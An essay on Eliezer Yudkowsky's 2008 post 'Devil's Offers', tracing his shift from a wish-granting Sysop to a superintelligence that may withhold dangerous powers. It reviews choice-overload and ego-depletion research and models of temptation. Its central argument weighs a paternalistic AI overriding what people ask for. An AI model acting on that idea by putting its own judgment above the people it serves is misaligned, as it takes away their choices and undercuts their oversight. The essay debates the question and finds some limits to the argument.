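# Yudkowsky's "Devil's Offers": why a benevolent superintelligence might withhold dangerous temptations

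## Background: Friendly AI, Fun Theory and the novel behind the post

"Devil's Offers" is a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on 25 December 2008. The post is about what a benevolent superintelligence, a very powerful and very kind machine, should offer to people. A devil's offer is a dangerous and tempting power that someone gives to people who could not have obtained it by themselves. Yudkowsky argues that the machine would not be helping people by giving them a tempting power that one bad decision could turn against them. He is ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence "may not offer certain choices".

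Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2001. According to Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, his main concern is developing a Friendly AI. In 2008 he was writing very quickly for Overcoming Bias, a blog to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. He took for granted a vocabulary that its regular readers already knew.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) distinguished a weak form, human thought at enormously higher speed, from a strong form, whose advantage over a human is more like a human's over a chimpanzee or a dog. The machines in "Devil's Offers" could edit a human brain on request and would understand the results much better than the person asking.

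Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article, describes it as a machine whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans. The description doesn't specify which actions are beneficial, so it could fit both a machine that grants every wish and one that refuses the foolish ones.

A singleton is a single agent or authority able to set the rules for the whole world. It could be a world government, but in Yudkowsky's writing it is usually a superintelligence without rivals. The idea matters here because withholding a dangerous power only works if nobody else supplies it, and a singleton has no competitors who could.

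In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would act on these idealised wishes where they agree.

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's inquiry, in posts from 2008 and 2009, into what would make a very long and very good life worth living. GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory* page quotes his motive for it. Critics, including George Orwell, had complained that authors never manage to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live, and Yudkowsky feared that people would not work towards a future they could not imagine enjoying. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* page lists "Devil's Offers" directly after "Harmful Options", which is about how an added option can hurt even a person who turns it down. So the post belongs to a discussion of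 what sort of world would be good to live in, and it does not cover how to build a superintelligence.

### Phaethon's coming of age

Yudkowsky opens with a scene from *The Golden Age*, a science fiction novel by John C. Wright. The story takes place in the Golden Oecumene, a libertarian society of the far future. Its superintelligent machines, the Sophotechs, give people whatever they lawfully ask for.

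Phaethon, the hero, has reached the day of his majority. If he passes the examinations called the Noetic tests, he will take command of all the powers of the Rhadamanth Sophotech. Most members of his house are not allowed to take the tests until they are in their eighties, and most fail their first two attempts. Many people in the Oecumene wait until they are a hundred for the full powers of an adult. Phaethon's father, Helion, has let him try five years early, over the objections of other branches of their school.

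Helion is nervous all the same. He says his son Phaethon will have "godlike powers" but still have the passions of an ordinary human being. Phaethon will be tempted to remove his human weaknesses by abrupt surgery on his own mind, as a group called the Invariants do to escape pain, and also to indulge them, as the Cacophiles do. Society will cheerfully feed any vice he likes and then stand by while he destroys himself, because the first law of the Golden Oecumene leaves people free to do anything peaceful, including harming themselves.

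Phaethon replies with an argument. He cannot be a child and an adult at once, and if he is an adult, he cannot be free to make his own successes without also being free to make his own mistakes. Helion thinks that "mistake" is too small a word. An adult who gives way to one moment of anger or foolishness has time enough to delete his own memory, his judgement or his free will, and after that nobody may force a cure on him. A cure needs his consent, and the faculty that would have consented may be the very thing he deleted. (Wright does let his citizens appoint a guardian in advance, under an agreement called a Werewolf Contract, but Phaethon is too proud to sign one.)

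Yudkowsky likes much of this world, which he calls an "otherwise shining Utopia". But he dislikes that its people must be stern and resistant for their entire lives, since a single lapse can be permanent. Perhaps a superintelligence could manage that without effort, but a human being, even a hundred-year-old one, probably could not. Yudkowsky adds that someone who could manage it might still prefer not to have to be so strong at every moment.

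Small risks of irreversible harm add up over a very long life. As an illustration, suppose that a citizen has a one in a thousand chance each year of giving way to a ruinous impulse. The chance of never giving way in a thousand years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The Noetic tests do little about this, because they examine a person on one day, and Helion is afraid of one bad hour at some point in the centuries that follow.

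People have always been able to ruin themselves, but Yudkowsky objects to the Sophotechs supplying the means. A man with no knowledge of neuroscience could not delete his own free will in an afternoon, but Phaethon can because a Sophotech will do it for him when he asks. The machines' help exposes people to dangers that they would not have met alone. The wiki summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* for a group rereading gives plainer examples of such help, including customised drugs and an easy escape into permanent virtual reality.

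Yudkowsky concedes that Wright would have had no story without this flaw in his utopia, and a society that a novelist designed to put his hero in peril is not evidence about how any real society would turn out. The novel is still a useful case because the Sophotechs are neither malicious nor stupid, and nobody coerces anybody. If something is still wrong in the Golden Oecumene, the fault must lie in the offering itself.

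### The wish-granting machine of 2001

In what he calls his "foolish youth", Yudkowsky himself thought something very much like this scene was a good idea. He believed a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. This fairly describes what he published at the time.

Most of the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* concerns how to give a machine goals that it can correct as it learns. For the content of those goals, Yudkowsky assumed what he called "volition-based Friendliness". The machine should not cause pain, death or alteration that a person has not agreed to, and should try to do something about such things where it finds them. It should also try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. The short version, in a list of frequently asked questions, is an AI that carries out a person's requests provided that this "doesn't hurt anyone else",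 a condition that does not exclude requests that hurt only the person making them.

The most ambitious application of this idea is the Sysop Scenario, named after the old computing term for a system operator. A Friendly superintelligence takes charge of all the matter in the Solar System and runs it roughly as an operating system runs a computer. Yudkowsky placed the Sysop somewhere between a "wish-granting genie" and a law of physics. Killing or altering people without their explicit permission would be as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. Within that limit, everyone would have complete freedom over their own affairs.

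Yudkowsky's reasons for having a single Sysop came from thinking about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which humanity lives as software in a great many independent communities, or "polises". He saw two problems with this arrangement. If every new superintelligence founds its own community, one will eventually be an aggressor and swallow everyone who lacks perfect defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. A ruling class behind perfect defences, however, could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop it. One underlying operating system, a singleton whose job is to prevent people from hurting each other, solves both problems.

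In the glossary, Yudkowsky described a Sysop that would carry out any request from the people living under it, even a request to become superintelligent, if the request respected the rules of citizenship. It would refuse, for example, requests to kill another person, to use more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, or to upgrade somebody against their will. These refusals all protect third parties, and the Sysop has no comparable job of preventing people from hurting themselves. Judging by the examples, a citizen who asked for an unwise edit to her own brain would receive it. This arrangement is very close to the first law of the Golden Oecumene.

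The Sysop would also make offers without waiting for anyone to ask. In Yudkowsky's sketch, it develops advanced nanotechnology, sweeps the Earth with it, and gives every living person a choice. They can become software and take a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay behind on Old Earth, perhaps only for as long as they need to think about it. This is a very clear example of the "untimely gift" he objected to in 2008, in which an agent descends from above with dangerous powers.

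Still, the young Yudkowsky was more careful than he later gave himself credit for. He said that the programmers would not get to decide whether there should be a Sysop, because the answer depended on facts that might still be unknown. He also said that all these speculations could turn out to be fundamentally wrong. He thought individual volition might be the only part of Friendliness that matters, but added that nobody could be that sure about the true nature of ethics. He treated fulfilling requests as an interim description of Friendliness, not its foundation.

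Yudkowsky had already encountered Helion's problem in Egan's *Diaspora*. He quoted a passage about citizens who go mad and cannot be helped, because the system forbids any intervention without consent and their minds are too damaged to give it. They may suffer for tens of thousands of years, which the narrator calls "the price of autonomy". Yudkowsky said that the passage had affected his entire train of thought about the future. He filled it with queries in square brackets, asking whether these people had not seen it coming and had not authorised help in advance. The queries suggest that he wanted to rescue the mad citizens, but with their own prior permission. He treated the matter then as part of the "fine detail" of Friendliness, but by 2008 he was treating it as the great flaw in a utopia.

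### What the 2004 proposal changed

In 2001 Yudkowsky used a person's "volition" to mean roughly what the person asks for or agrees to. In 2004 he distinguished the two. In his example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and a helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has not helped him.

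Yudkowsky then considered a harder case than a single missing fact. Someone gives Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it complies. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between this "murder by genie bottle" and murder by bullet. On this view, a warning does not excuse the person who supplied the genie. The same judgment applies to the Golden Oecumene, where Phaethon's only protection from the Sophotech is a warning from his father. "Devil's Offers" adapts the phrase to "suicide by genie bottle".

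Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another this way. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he wrote. He thought people were bad at working out what their friends would want on reflection, and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his decision.

The other large change was from individuals to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky argued against simply having the machine give each person their own wish, because that choice could not be reversed. A machine that begins from the combined volition of humanity can later move to individual wishes if humanity turns out to want that, but one that begins from individual wishes cannot revise the rules by which individuals affect each other, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He also worried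 about infants. Nothing in the mind of a six-month-old contains the plan of becoming a human adult, so a machine that consulted only the infant's own volition might send it off in some quite different direction. Yudkowsky thought this would be taking a philosophy too far.

Yudkowsky said he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. He was no longer sure, though he had not rejected libertarianism. He granted that if it is correct, his new design was a mistake, because it leaves room for coercion. He guessed that humanity's volition should settle on a small set of background rules, few enough for people to learn and understand, and should not arrange every detail of individual lives. A world where people cannot get certain powers just by asking would fit that description.

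But the 2004 proposal does not yet contain the thesis of "Devil's Offers". There, Fred comes to the genie with a wish, and the question is whether the genie should grant it. In 2008 Yudkowsky asks whether anyone should have put the bottle in front of Fred at all. He believes, though he is not certain of his memory, that he was reading *The Golden Age* when he arrived at the general principle that offering people powers beyond their own does not always help them.

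### Why he had believed it

Yudkowsky's explanation of his earlier view is unflattering. He had come to believe something because it was easy to market to other people.

A future is easier to market if people imagine having a lot of control over it, because it then sounds less frightening. They can tell themselves that they won't choose any of the terrible things that might happen. Without that choice, they begin to imagine somebody else choosing those things for them. Yudkowsky compares this with an acquaintance who is afraid of flying and drives across the country instead. Flying is much safer, but driving leaves him in control. People who take comfort in control assume they will choose well, and Yudkowsky thinks psychological research on human judgement gives little support to that assumption.

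Yudkowsky says he was afraid of what people would say if he defended a paternalistic superintelligence, though he was not especially afraid of one himself. Believing in it would have obliged him to defend it, so he "managed not to believe it". He assured people that a superintelligence would respect their decisions, and he believed this too. He calls this a pernicious sort of self-deception.

Yudkowsky was recalling his own motives some seven years later, when he had reason to think poorly of the old view, so this confession may not be the whole explanation. *Creating Friendly AI* contains other motives unrelated to public relations. It says that handing the question of what is good back to each individual "enormously simplifies a lot of moral issues", which would appeal to someone trying to specify a machine's goals. In 2004, Yudkowsky had explained his change of mind more plainly, saying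 that he had learned more and thought longer. These explanations can all be true.

The confession also wouldn't show that the old view was wrong, even if it is entirely accurate, because a belief can be both easy to sell and correct. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that receiving an offer can leave a person worse off even if they were always free to refuse it.

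## How an option can harm someone who never takes it

Yudkowsky had already given his reasons in *Harmful Options* (2008). His starting point is *The Paradox of Choice*, a book by the psychologist Barry Schwartz about how extra choices can make people less happy. He admits that he had read only some of the research behind the book, not the book itself. Before explaining how extra choices can do harm, he describes a reasoner whom they could not harm.

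### Ideal reasoners and limited ones

Suppose a person is doing X and someone offers her Y, which is worse. If she knows Y is worse, she can keep doing X, so an ideal reasoner never loses by gaining an option. Yudkowsky thinks that if such a reasoner regretted an extra option, its way of deciding would be flawed, because it would have to expect itself to pick the worse thing when offered it.

This argument assumes that she can tell X from Y. A commenter on the post objected with the story of the lady and the tiger. A man must open one of two unmarked doors, one with a lady behind it and the other with a tiger, so he has an even chance of finding the lady. Adding a third door with a second tiger lowers his chance to one in three, however well he reasons.

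Yudkowsky's first exception is a reasoner with limited computing power. Evaluating each option takes effort, so extra options can make the reasoner do worse. He points out that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were the winning one.

The effort of inspecting options is not always enough to make a longer list worse. In *Rational Choice Overload*, De Lara and Dean (2024) consider a shopper who inspects items one at a time and can stop whenever she likes and keep a default, such as buying nothing. If each inspection takes the same effort and she knows how good the items generally are, a longer list never makes her more likely to end up with the default. A longer list can make the default more likely if inspecting gets more tiring as she goes on, if she fixes the number of inspections in advance, or if she has to learn how good the range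 is from the items she sees. For example, a shopper who tastes several bad jams may sensibly conclude that the shop's jams are generally bad and leave, even though there is a good one on the shelf.

De Lara and Dean then gave 621 people online a series of choices between a fixed sum of money and up to twenty other sums, each written as an arithmetic problem and hidden until the person uncovered it. Larger sets led people to keep the fixed sum too often. Most of these mistakes came from people who started searching but gave up before finding anything better, which they did more readily when the first values suggested a poor set. So Yudkowsky's claim about limited reasoners holds, at least when the extra options are tiring or discouraging.

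### The thirteen desserts

Human beings have weaknesses besides slow computing. Yudkowsky demonstrates one by breaking off to ask whether the reader would like to finish the post or watch a surprising video instead. (The link led to a Rick Astley song, the standard internet prank of the time.)

Yudkowsky also argues that extra options can cause regret. Someone who chooses one dessert from a menu of fourteen passes up thirteen others, compared with only one on a menu of two. He expects the person with the longer menu to be less happy because people feel losses more strongly than gains (loss aversion). He says losses are felt 2 to 2.5 times as strongly, but doesn't name a study. He orders his own desserts quickly and then puts the menu away.

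The argument depends less on the exact ratio than on whether people count passed-up options as losses at all. A diner never owned the thirteen desserts, so Yudkowsky also has to assume that people experience such options as losses and add them up. If people did add them up at full weight, the menu of fourteen would make them miserable even at a ratio of 1. Studies of large menus test this assumption more directly than any measurement of the ratio could.

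Extra options can also make whatever a person chooses look worse, because some other option is better in some respect. A luxury car looks wonderful beside a Crown Victoria, an ordinary American saloon. With more cars to choose from, the buyer notices that it is slower than the Ferrari, uses more petrol than the Prius and is not quite as handsome as the Mustang.

The most famous evidence that large menus do harm comes from a field study published in 2000, in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a Californian supermarket. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a 2024 review, reports that when the table held 24 jams, 60 per cent of passers-by stopped, but only 3 per cent of those bought any. When it held six, 40 per cent stopped and 30 per cent of those bought some. The buyers who had chosen from six were also happier with their jam.

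Later studies did not find this consistently. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of virtually zero. But the results varied widely, so some large menus may do harm while others help. A later meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues, of 99 observations and 7,202 people, found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they are not set on buying. The finding about options that are hard to compare gives some indirect support to Yudkowsky's point about the cars.

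Many of the older experiments may also have been too weak to detect overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that if 12 per cent of passers-by buy when offered six jams, about 40 per cent should buy when offered 24, assuming that liking one jam is independent of liking another. An experimenter who found equal sales at both tables would report no overload, even though the larger table sold far less than predicted. In their own experiment, 1,832 people chose between a plain payment of seven points and up to twelve sums spelled out in words, only two of which were worth more than seven. When offered all twelve sums, 22 per cent kept the plain payment. Significantly fewer kept it when offered certain smaller sets, even though the full set included every option in them. This is strong evidence that overload exists, but Dean and colleagues chose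 the task because they expected it to produce overload.

Large studies of shoppers have mixed results. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes an experiment in which more than 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba received follow-up messages showing one to four products. Purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four. But Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López (2022), in *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales*, averaged 1,936 estimates and found that increasing the range of products by 1 per cent increases the benefit by about 0.08 per cent.

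But Yudkowsky's claim is about how people feel, and sales are a poor guide to that. Aline Mara Meurer's meta-analysis of 112 observations and 13,156 people found that large menus had some of their largest effects on regret. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave 2,248 people £2.50 each to keep or donate. With more charities to choose from, people gave slightly more (about four pence) and were more satisfied, but they also tended to feel more regret. So a person can feel more regret and still be better off. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post had relayed much the same objection from the philosopher David Schmidtz, who held that people can be anxious and confused without being worse off on balance.

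The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the regret mechanism. Some large menus make people regretful, but there is no good evidence that large menus make people unhappy in general. In any case, all of this research is about the number of options, and a single devil's offer can be enough to harm someone.

### The refused cookie

Yudkowsky also cited from memory an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate one or never saw one. He concluded that resisting temptation uses up mental energy.

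He accurately remembered the experiment, which is the founding study of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control depletes a limited supply of it. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues put students in a room with cookies and radishes and told some of them to eat only the radishes. FORRT's teaching page *Ego Depletion* describes the design, which included a control group that saw no food. Everyone then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. According to The Aquila Report's *Everything Is Crumbling*, the radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes, while the cookie eaters lasted 19 minutes on average, about as long as the control group.

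Psychologists measure such effects with a number called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A 2010 meta-analysis of ego depletion put d at a substantial 0.62, but in 2016 a replication across many laboratories found results consistent with no effect. Discover magazine quotes both the replication and the reply by Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, who objected that the task might not have depleted anyone's self-control.

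That was a reasonable objection, but replications with other tasks also found little effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 1,775 people in twelve laboratories and found a d of 0.10, or 0.16 without the participants who might have answered at random. Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, using one of two procedures. They found a d of 0.06, which means the two groups' results overlapped almost completely. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the modest one they had predicted.

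The newest large study gives the theory more support than earlier ones did. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the earlier tasks had been too easy. They had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required looking away from whatever caught their eye, then tested how well they could hold back a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size d was between 0.31 and 0.35 and varied very little between samples.

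None of these replications involved turning down a cookie, but doing so is much more like the brief tasks, which had almost no effect, than like 40 minutes of hard concentration. So refusing one treat probably does not make a person noticeably worse at thinking afterwards, and this part of the post has not held up. Having to resist a temptation for hours might well have that effect.

### What a refused temptation costs

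Resisting temptation can also be unpleasant, whether or not it affects a later test. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives a precise way to describe this discomfort. In its example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. If both are on the menu and she resists, she is better off than if there were only hamburgers, but worse off than at a restaurant that doesn't serve them.

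Gul and Pesendorfer give the worth of a menu A as

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both in A.

Here u(x) is the considered value of an option, the value she gives it when nothing is tempting her, and v(x) is its pull at the moment of choice. She picks the option with the highest sum of value and pull. The last term subtracts the strongest pull on the menu. If she takes the most tempting option, its pull cancels out and she loses nothing to self-control. If she takes something else, she loses the difference between the two pulls. If every option pulls equally, the formula reduces to the highest u on the menu, so an extra option can never hurt her, as with Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner.

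Suppose a video game has an honest path to the goal, with u = 10 and v = 0, and the designers add a shortcut with u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | u + v | Choice | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest path alone | 10 | Honest path | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Shortcut added, with a pull of 5 | 10 against 9 | Honest path | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Shortcut added, with a pull of 8 | 10 against 12 | Shortcut | 12 − 8 = 4 |

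With a pull of 5, the player never takes the shortcut, but its presence still halves the value of her game. Someone who recorded only her choices would think the shortcut had made no difference, because she takes the honest path just as she did before. With a pull of 8, she gives in and the game is worth 4, the same as if the shortcut were the only path.

Below a pull of 6, she refuses the shortcut, and each extra point of pull lowers the value of her menu by one point. Above 6, she takes the shortcut and loses nothing further. So in this model, refusing an offer never harms her more than accepting it would have. This limit on the harm is low for a shortcut in a game, but it rises with the danger of the offer. If the player is offered a ruinous power with u = −90 and v = 60, she refuses it, because 10 is more than −90 + 60 = −30, but her menu is now worth 10 − 60 = −50.

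Yudkowsky had imagined a similar story, in which a devil follows a man around and makes his life miserable only by offering him things, all of which the man refuses. The devil must be able to grant wishes, but he never has to grant one. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, this is not paradoxical. The devil should choose offers terrible enough that the man keeps refusing them but attractive enough that every refusal hurts.

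Whether the man is worse off overall, or only one side of him is, depends on the model of temptation. In older economic models, a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, so removing the temptation makes her better off without harming a later self.

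The model counts only the most tempting option on a menu, which is probably wrong for a man whose devil makes him a hundred offers a day. In the model, a second shortcut with a pull of 5 would leave the player no worse off. This follows from Set Betweenness, the assumption that if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. If temptations added up instead, two such shortcuts would take 10 points from her and leave the game worth nothing, which is less than either shortcut is worth alone. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could work like this, but they exclude it to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

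The formula follows from four assumptions about how a person ranks menus. It doesn't measure how strong anyone's temptations are, and it implies that an untaken option does no harm to someone who never feels tempted. It relies only on the familiar fact that people sometimes find it unpleasant to resist things and would rather not have them in the house, so it doesn't depend on ego depletion.

### Losing the default

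In the table, the honest path has a considered value of 10 whether or not there is a shortcut, but Yudkowsky also complained that the shortcut makes the honest path itself worse. He imagines a corridor, always visible out of the corner of the player's eye, that runs past all the enemies to the goal and where the player still gets every reward along the way. Even a player who firmly refuses to use it knows, with every alien she shoots, that there was an easier path. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, Yudkowsky writes that the bypass makes the challenge "feel less real".

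Yudkowsky cites no experiment to support this, and the supporting comments under his post are anecdotal. One reader had played *Skyrim* on a hard setting and found it more satisfying, but was tempted to lower the difficulty after every bad battle. Another said that the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, which lead around almost every obstacle, spoil an otherwise well-designed game.

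The philosopher J. David Velleman had already made a more general argument in his 1992 paper *Against the Right to Die*, which he later revised. Suppose I am not coming to your dinner party because you have not invited me. If you invite me, I can come or decline, but I can no longer be absent without having declined. I may accept because I prefer coming to declining, and still wish you had never invited me.

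Velleman is writing about euthanasia, and he assumes that patients never choose wrongly to show that he is not worried about mistakes. Ordinarily nobody has to justify being alive. Once a patient has the formal option of dying, other people may see her survival as her own decision, and they can ask her to justify it. If she cannot satisfy her family, she may lose the respect and company that made her life worth living. She may then be right to choose death, although she would have been best off without the option. Velleman compares this with duelling in a society obsessed with honour, where a man may have good reason to accept a challenge only because he was free to refuse it.

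He draws on earlier cases from Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin. A union leader who has no authority to accept a pay cut has a stronger bargaining position than one who does. A night cashier is safer if he cannot open the safe, because robbers will leave him alone. A cashier who opens the safe at gunpoint makes the right choice, but he would have been better off unable to open it.

Velleman thinks that we often could not solve the problem by first asking people whether they want the option. Asking you whether you would like an invitation puts you in much the same awkward position as inviting you.

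Velleman's conclusion about euthanasia is controversial. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* rejects his claim that a right to euthanasia puts pressure on the dying. That dispute is largely about how families and doctors would behave, and Velleman himself accepts that some patients would rightly welcome the option. His more basic point, which needs no evidence from psychology, is that anyone who receives an offer, even an ideal reasoner, can no longer keep things as they are without having chosen to.

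Whether the loss matters depends on the case. Many people climb mountains that have a cable car, and some may be prouder for having ignored it. But a Sophotech could offer to delete anyone's grief. A widow who kept hers would then be grieving by choice, and her friends might start to ask her why.

Velleman's patients never choose wrongly, but Yudkowsky thought real people were less reliable. Near the end of "Harmful Options" he points to weakness of will and to the many foolish choices that psychologists can reproduce on demand. Some people will take the worse option, and if it gives them a dangerous enough power, taking it once is enough to cause harm.

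## The argument: offering a power and growing into it

Yudkowsky does not lay out the argument of "Devil's Offers" in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Some powers let a person do herself permanent harm in a single moment.
2. Human beings have moments of weakness and make mistakes, and they are poor judges of how prone they are to both.
3. Having to resist such a power every day for a whole life is a burden, even for someone who always manages it.
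4. A person who could not have obtained the power by herself faces neither the danger nor the burden until someone offers it to her.
5. So someone who offers her the power early is not helping her.

The conclusion also requires that the power does more harm than good, and Yudkowsky says little about the good. Someone who can edit her own brain might delete her judgement, but she might also cure her depression. A helper may be able to provide the cure without the danger. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the post, wanted a machine that would refuse a clumsy edit and suggest a better one. If someone asked to be less aggressive, it might warn him that he would also lose his ambition, then offer a subtler change with the effect he wanted. If a helper can do that, people lose little by not having the editing tools.

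### How often people lapse

Yudkowsky gives no figures for how often people would give in. As an illustration, if a citizen of the Golden Oecumene had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of giving in to a ruinous temptation, her chance of getting through a century without doing so would be 0.9999 to the power of 36,525, or about 2.6 per cent.

This assumes that everyone is equally weak. If nine citizens in ten never give way, and the tenth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each day, the average daily risk is the same, but over a century practically all the harm falls on that tenth, nearly all of whom are ruined. It then matters a great deal whether anyone can tell in advance who is vulnerable. Yudkowsky doubts that people can tell this about themselves, and asks his readers whether they trust themselves "to know when to trust yourself". A superintelligence might be able to tell, and could then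 offer the power only to people who would be safe with it. The premise about lapses therefore supports withholding the power from some people more clearly than it supports withholding it from everyone.

### Three ways to get a dangerous power

Yudkowsky judges a dangerous power differently depending on whether people grow into it, buy it from one another, or receive it from an agent far above them. He expects that a mind that kept getting smarter would eventually be able to edit its own source code, and could then "bliss itself out" if it chose. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he writes that protecting people from their own abilities in this way "may be too much interference". He considers it very different for an agent far above people to give them the same power, which is why he called the post "Devil's Offers" and not "Dangerous Choices". He considers sales between people an intermediate case.

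The agent above could also be human. In a comment under *31 Laws of Fun*, one of Yudkowsky's examples is a corporation of experienced neurologists selling to a lone eighteen-year-old. The neurologists can produce temptations far beyond anything the eighteen-year-old could have invented alone.

Sales between equals complicate this argument. Once one neuroscientist learns to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres safely enough to sell the procedure, her customers can buy the power without growing into it. A superintelligence that merely made no offers would protect people only until then. To keep the power out of reach, it would also have to forbid the sale, which is a much greater interference than making no offers. Yudkowsky mentions both allowing and prohibiting such sales, but doesn't choose between them.

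Yudkowsky is tentative elsewhere too. He asks whether helping people towards a dangerous power makes their world any better, without answering directly. When he discusses what a singleton might prohibit, he says he is drifting into plots for science fiction novels, and that he would rather not have to order the real world by his own "childish wisdom". Some of this caution remains in the wiki summary that MinibearRex reposted, which describes it as "questionable" whether such offers help.

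### Werewolf Contracts

Several readers thought that the Golden Oecumene could keep its offers if its citizens had better protection against their own lapses. The commenter James Miller pointed out that Wright had already included such protection in the Werewolf Contract, which lets a guardian use force to keep the signer away from addictions and bad mental alterations. One moment of weakness can then no longer destroy him.

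Yudkowsky asked what gives a person's past self the right to coerce his future self. For example, could a Christian sign a contract allowing the Church to convert him back if he lost his faith? If the law refuses to enforce some of these contracts, lawmakers already have an idea of which states of mind are bad, and someone will ask why they don't outlaw those states.

Miller replied that his rationality varies. Over an endless life he will almost certainly be much less rational at some hour than he is today, and he could do himself great harm then. His present self is the better judge of what should happen in that hour. He could not list all the bad states of mind in advance, because there are too many combinations of minds and circumstances, but a guardian could judge each case as it arose.

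This is a good answer for temporary lapses, but it does not cover the Christian, whose loss of faith may be lasting and carefully considered. A guardian would have to distinguish his case from a lapse.

Yudkowsky's stronger reply was that some people will not sign. Phaethon refuses out of pride, and Yudkowsky thought that many real people are at least that foolish and that it would be cruel to let them suffer horribly for it. A society could protect the careless by making the contract automatic unless people opted out, but Phaethon would presumably opt out. Miller granted that many people alive today would do themselves great harm in Wright's world, and said he would prefer the Sophotechs to be somewhat paternalistic in that case.

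The contracts came up again under *31 Laws of Fun*, in a comment signed with Wright's name. Yudkowsky asked whether the commenter was Wright or someone objecting on his behalf. The commenter argued that a society advanced enough to create these temptations could also counteract them. Citizens of the Golden Oecumene, for example, can easily buy an iron will. Every thousand years all minds also join in a Grand Transcendence, which pulls one character out of the illusion she has chosen to live in and makes her decide again whether to return.

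Yudkowsky accepted that if everyone signed a Werewolf Contract and the contracts worked, that would be "fine enough", because nobody would then be living with constant temptation. But he thought people might be better off if nobody ever introduced "the poisons". Buying an iron will is also risky, because it means editing the brain, and someone who bought a badly made one might be too stubborn to have it removed.

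### Waiting periods

A simpler protection is to make people wait. Suppose the citizen with a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of lapsing must confirm her choice on a later day, and that lapses on the two days are independent. The chance that she lapses on both days is 1 in 100 million. Over a century, only about 1 person in 2,700 would come to harm, compared with more than 97 per cent without the waiting period.

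But bad days tend to cluster. If someone who lapses has an even chance of still being in the same state when she has to confirm, about 84 per cent of people will ruin themselves within the century. The wait has to be long enough for the mood to pass. One commenter suggested requiring a person to hold to the decision for ten continuous hours, or even for a tenth of her life. Ten hours might be long enough for a fit of anger to pass but would be far too short for grief.

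A waiting period, however long, does not prevent a lasting misjudgement. For example, someone who has believed for thirty years that she would be better off unable to feel grief will confirm her choice every time she is asked.

Another commenter proposed a trial period after the edit, like the Windows XP feature that restores the old screen resolution unless the user confirms the new one. A commenter called nazgulnarsil saw that such a trial can fail, because an edit that changes what a person wants also changes the standard by which she judges the edit. Someone who has deleted every desire except the desire for bliss, for example, will confirm the change.

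An automatic reset would avoid this problem by restoring her whether or not she wanted it. But she would have to agree to it beforehand, because the law of the Golden Oecumene forbids anyone to force a cure on her. That agreement would amount to a short Werewolf Contract. Yudkowsky also worried that people who think of an edit as a test might ignore a machine's "No" because they believe they could always go back.

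### A warning from an earring

The strongest example of a warning that fails comes from "The Whispering Earring", a very short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. He published it under his first name in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012). When someone puts on the earring, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. It then advises her on her decisions, and its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself.

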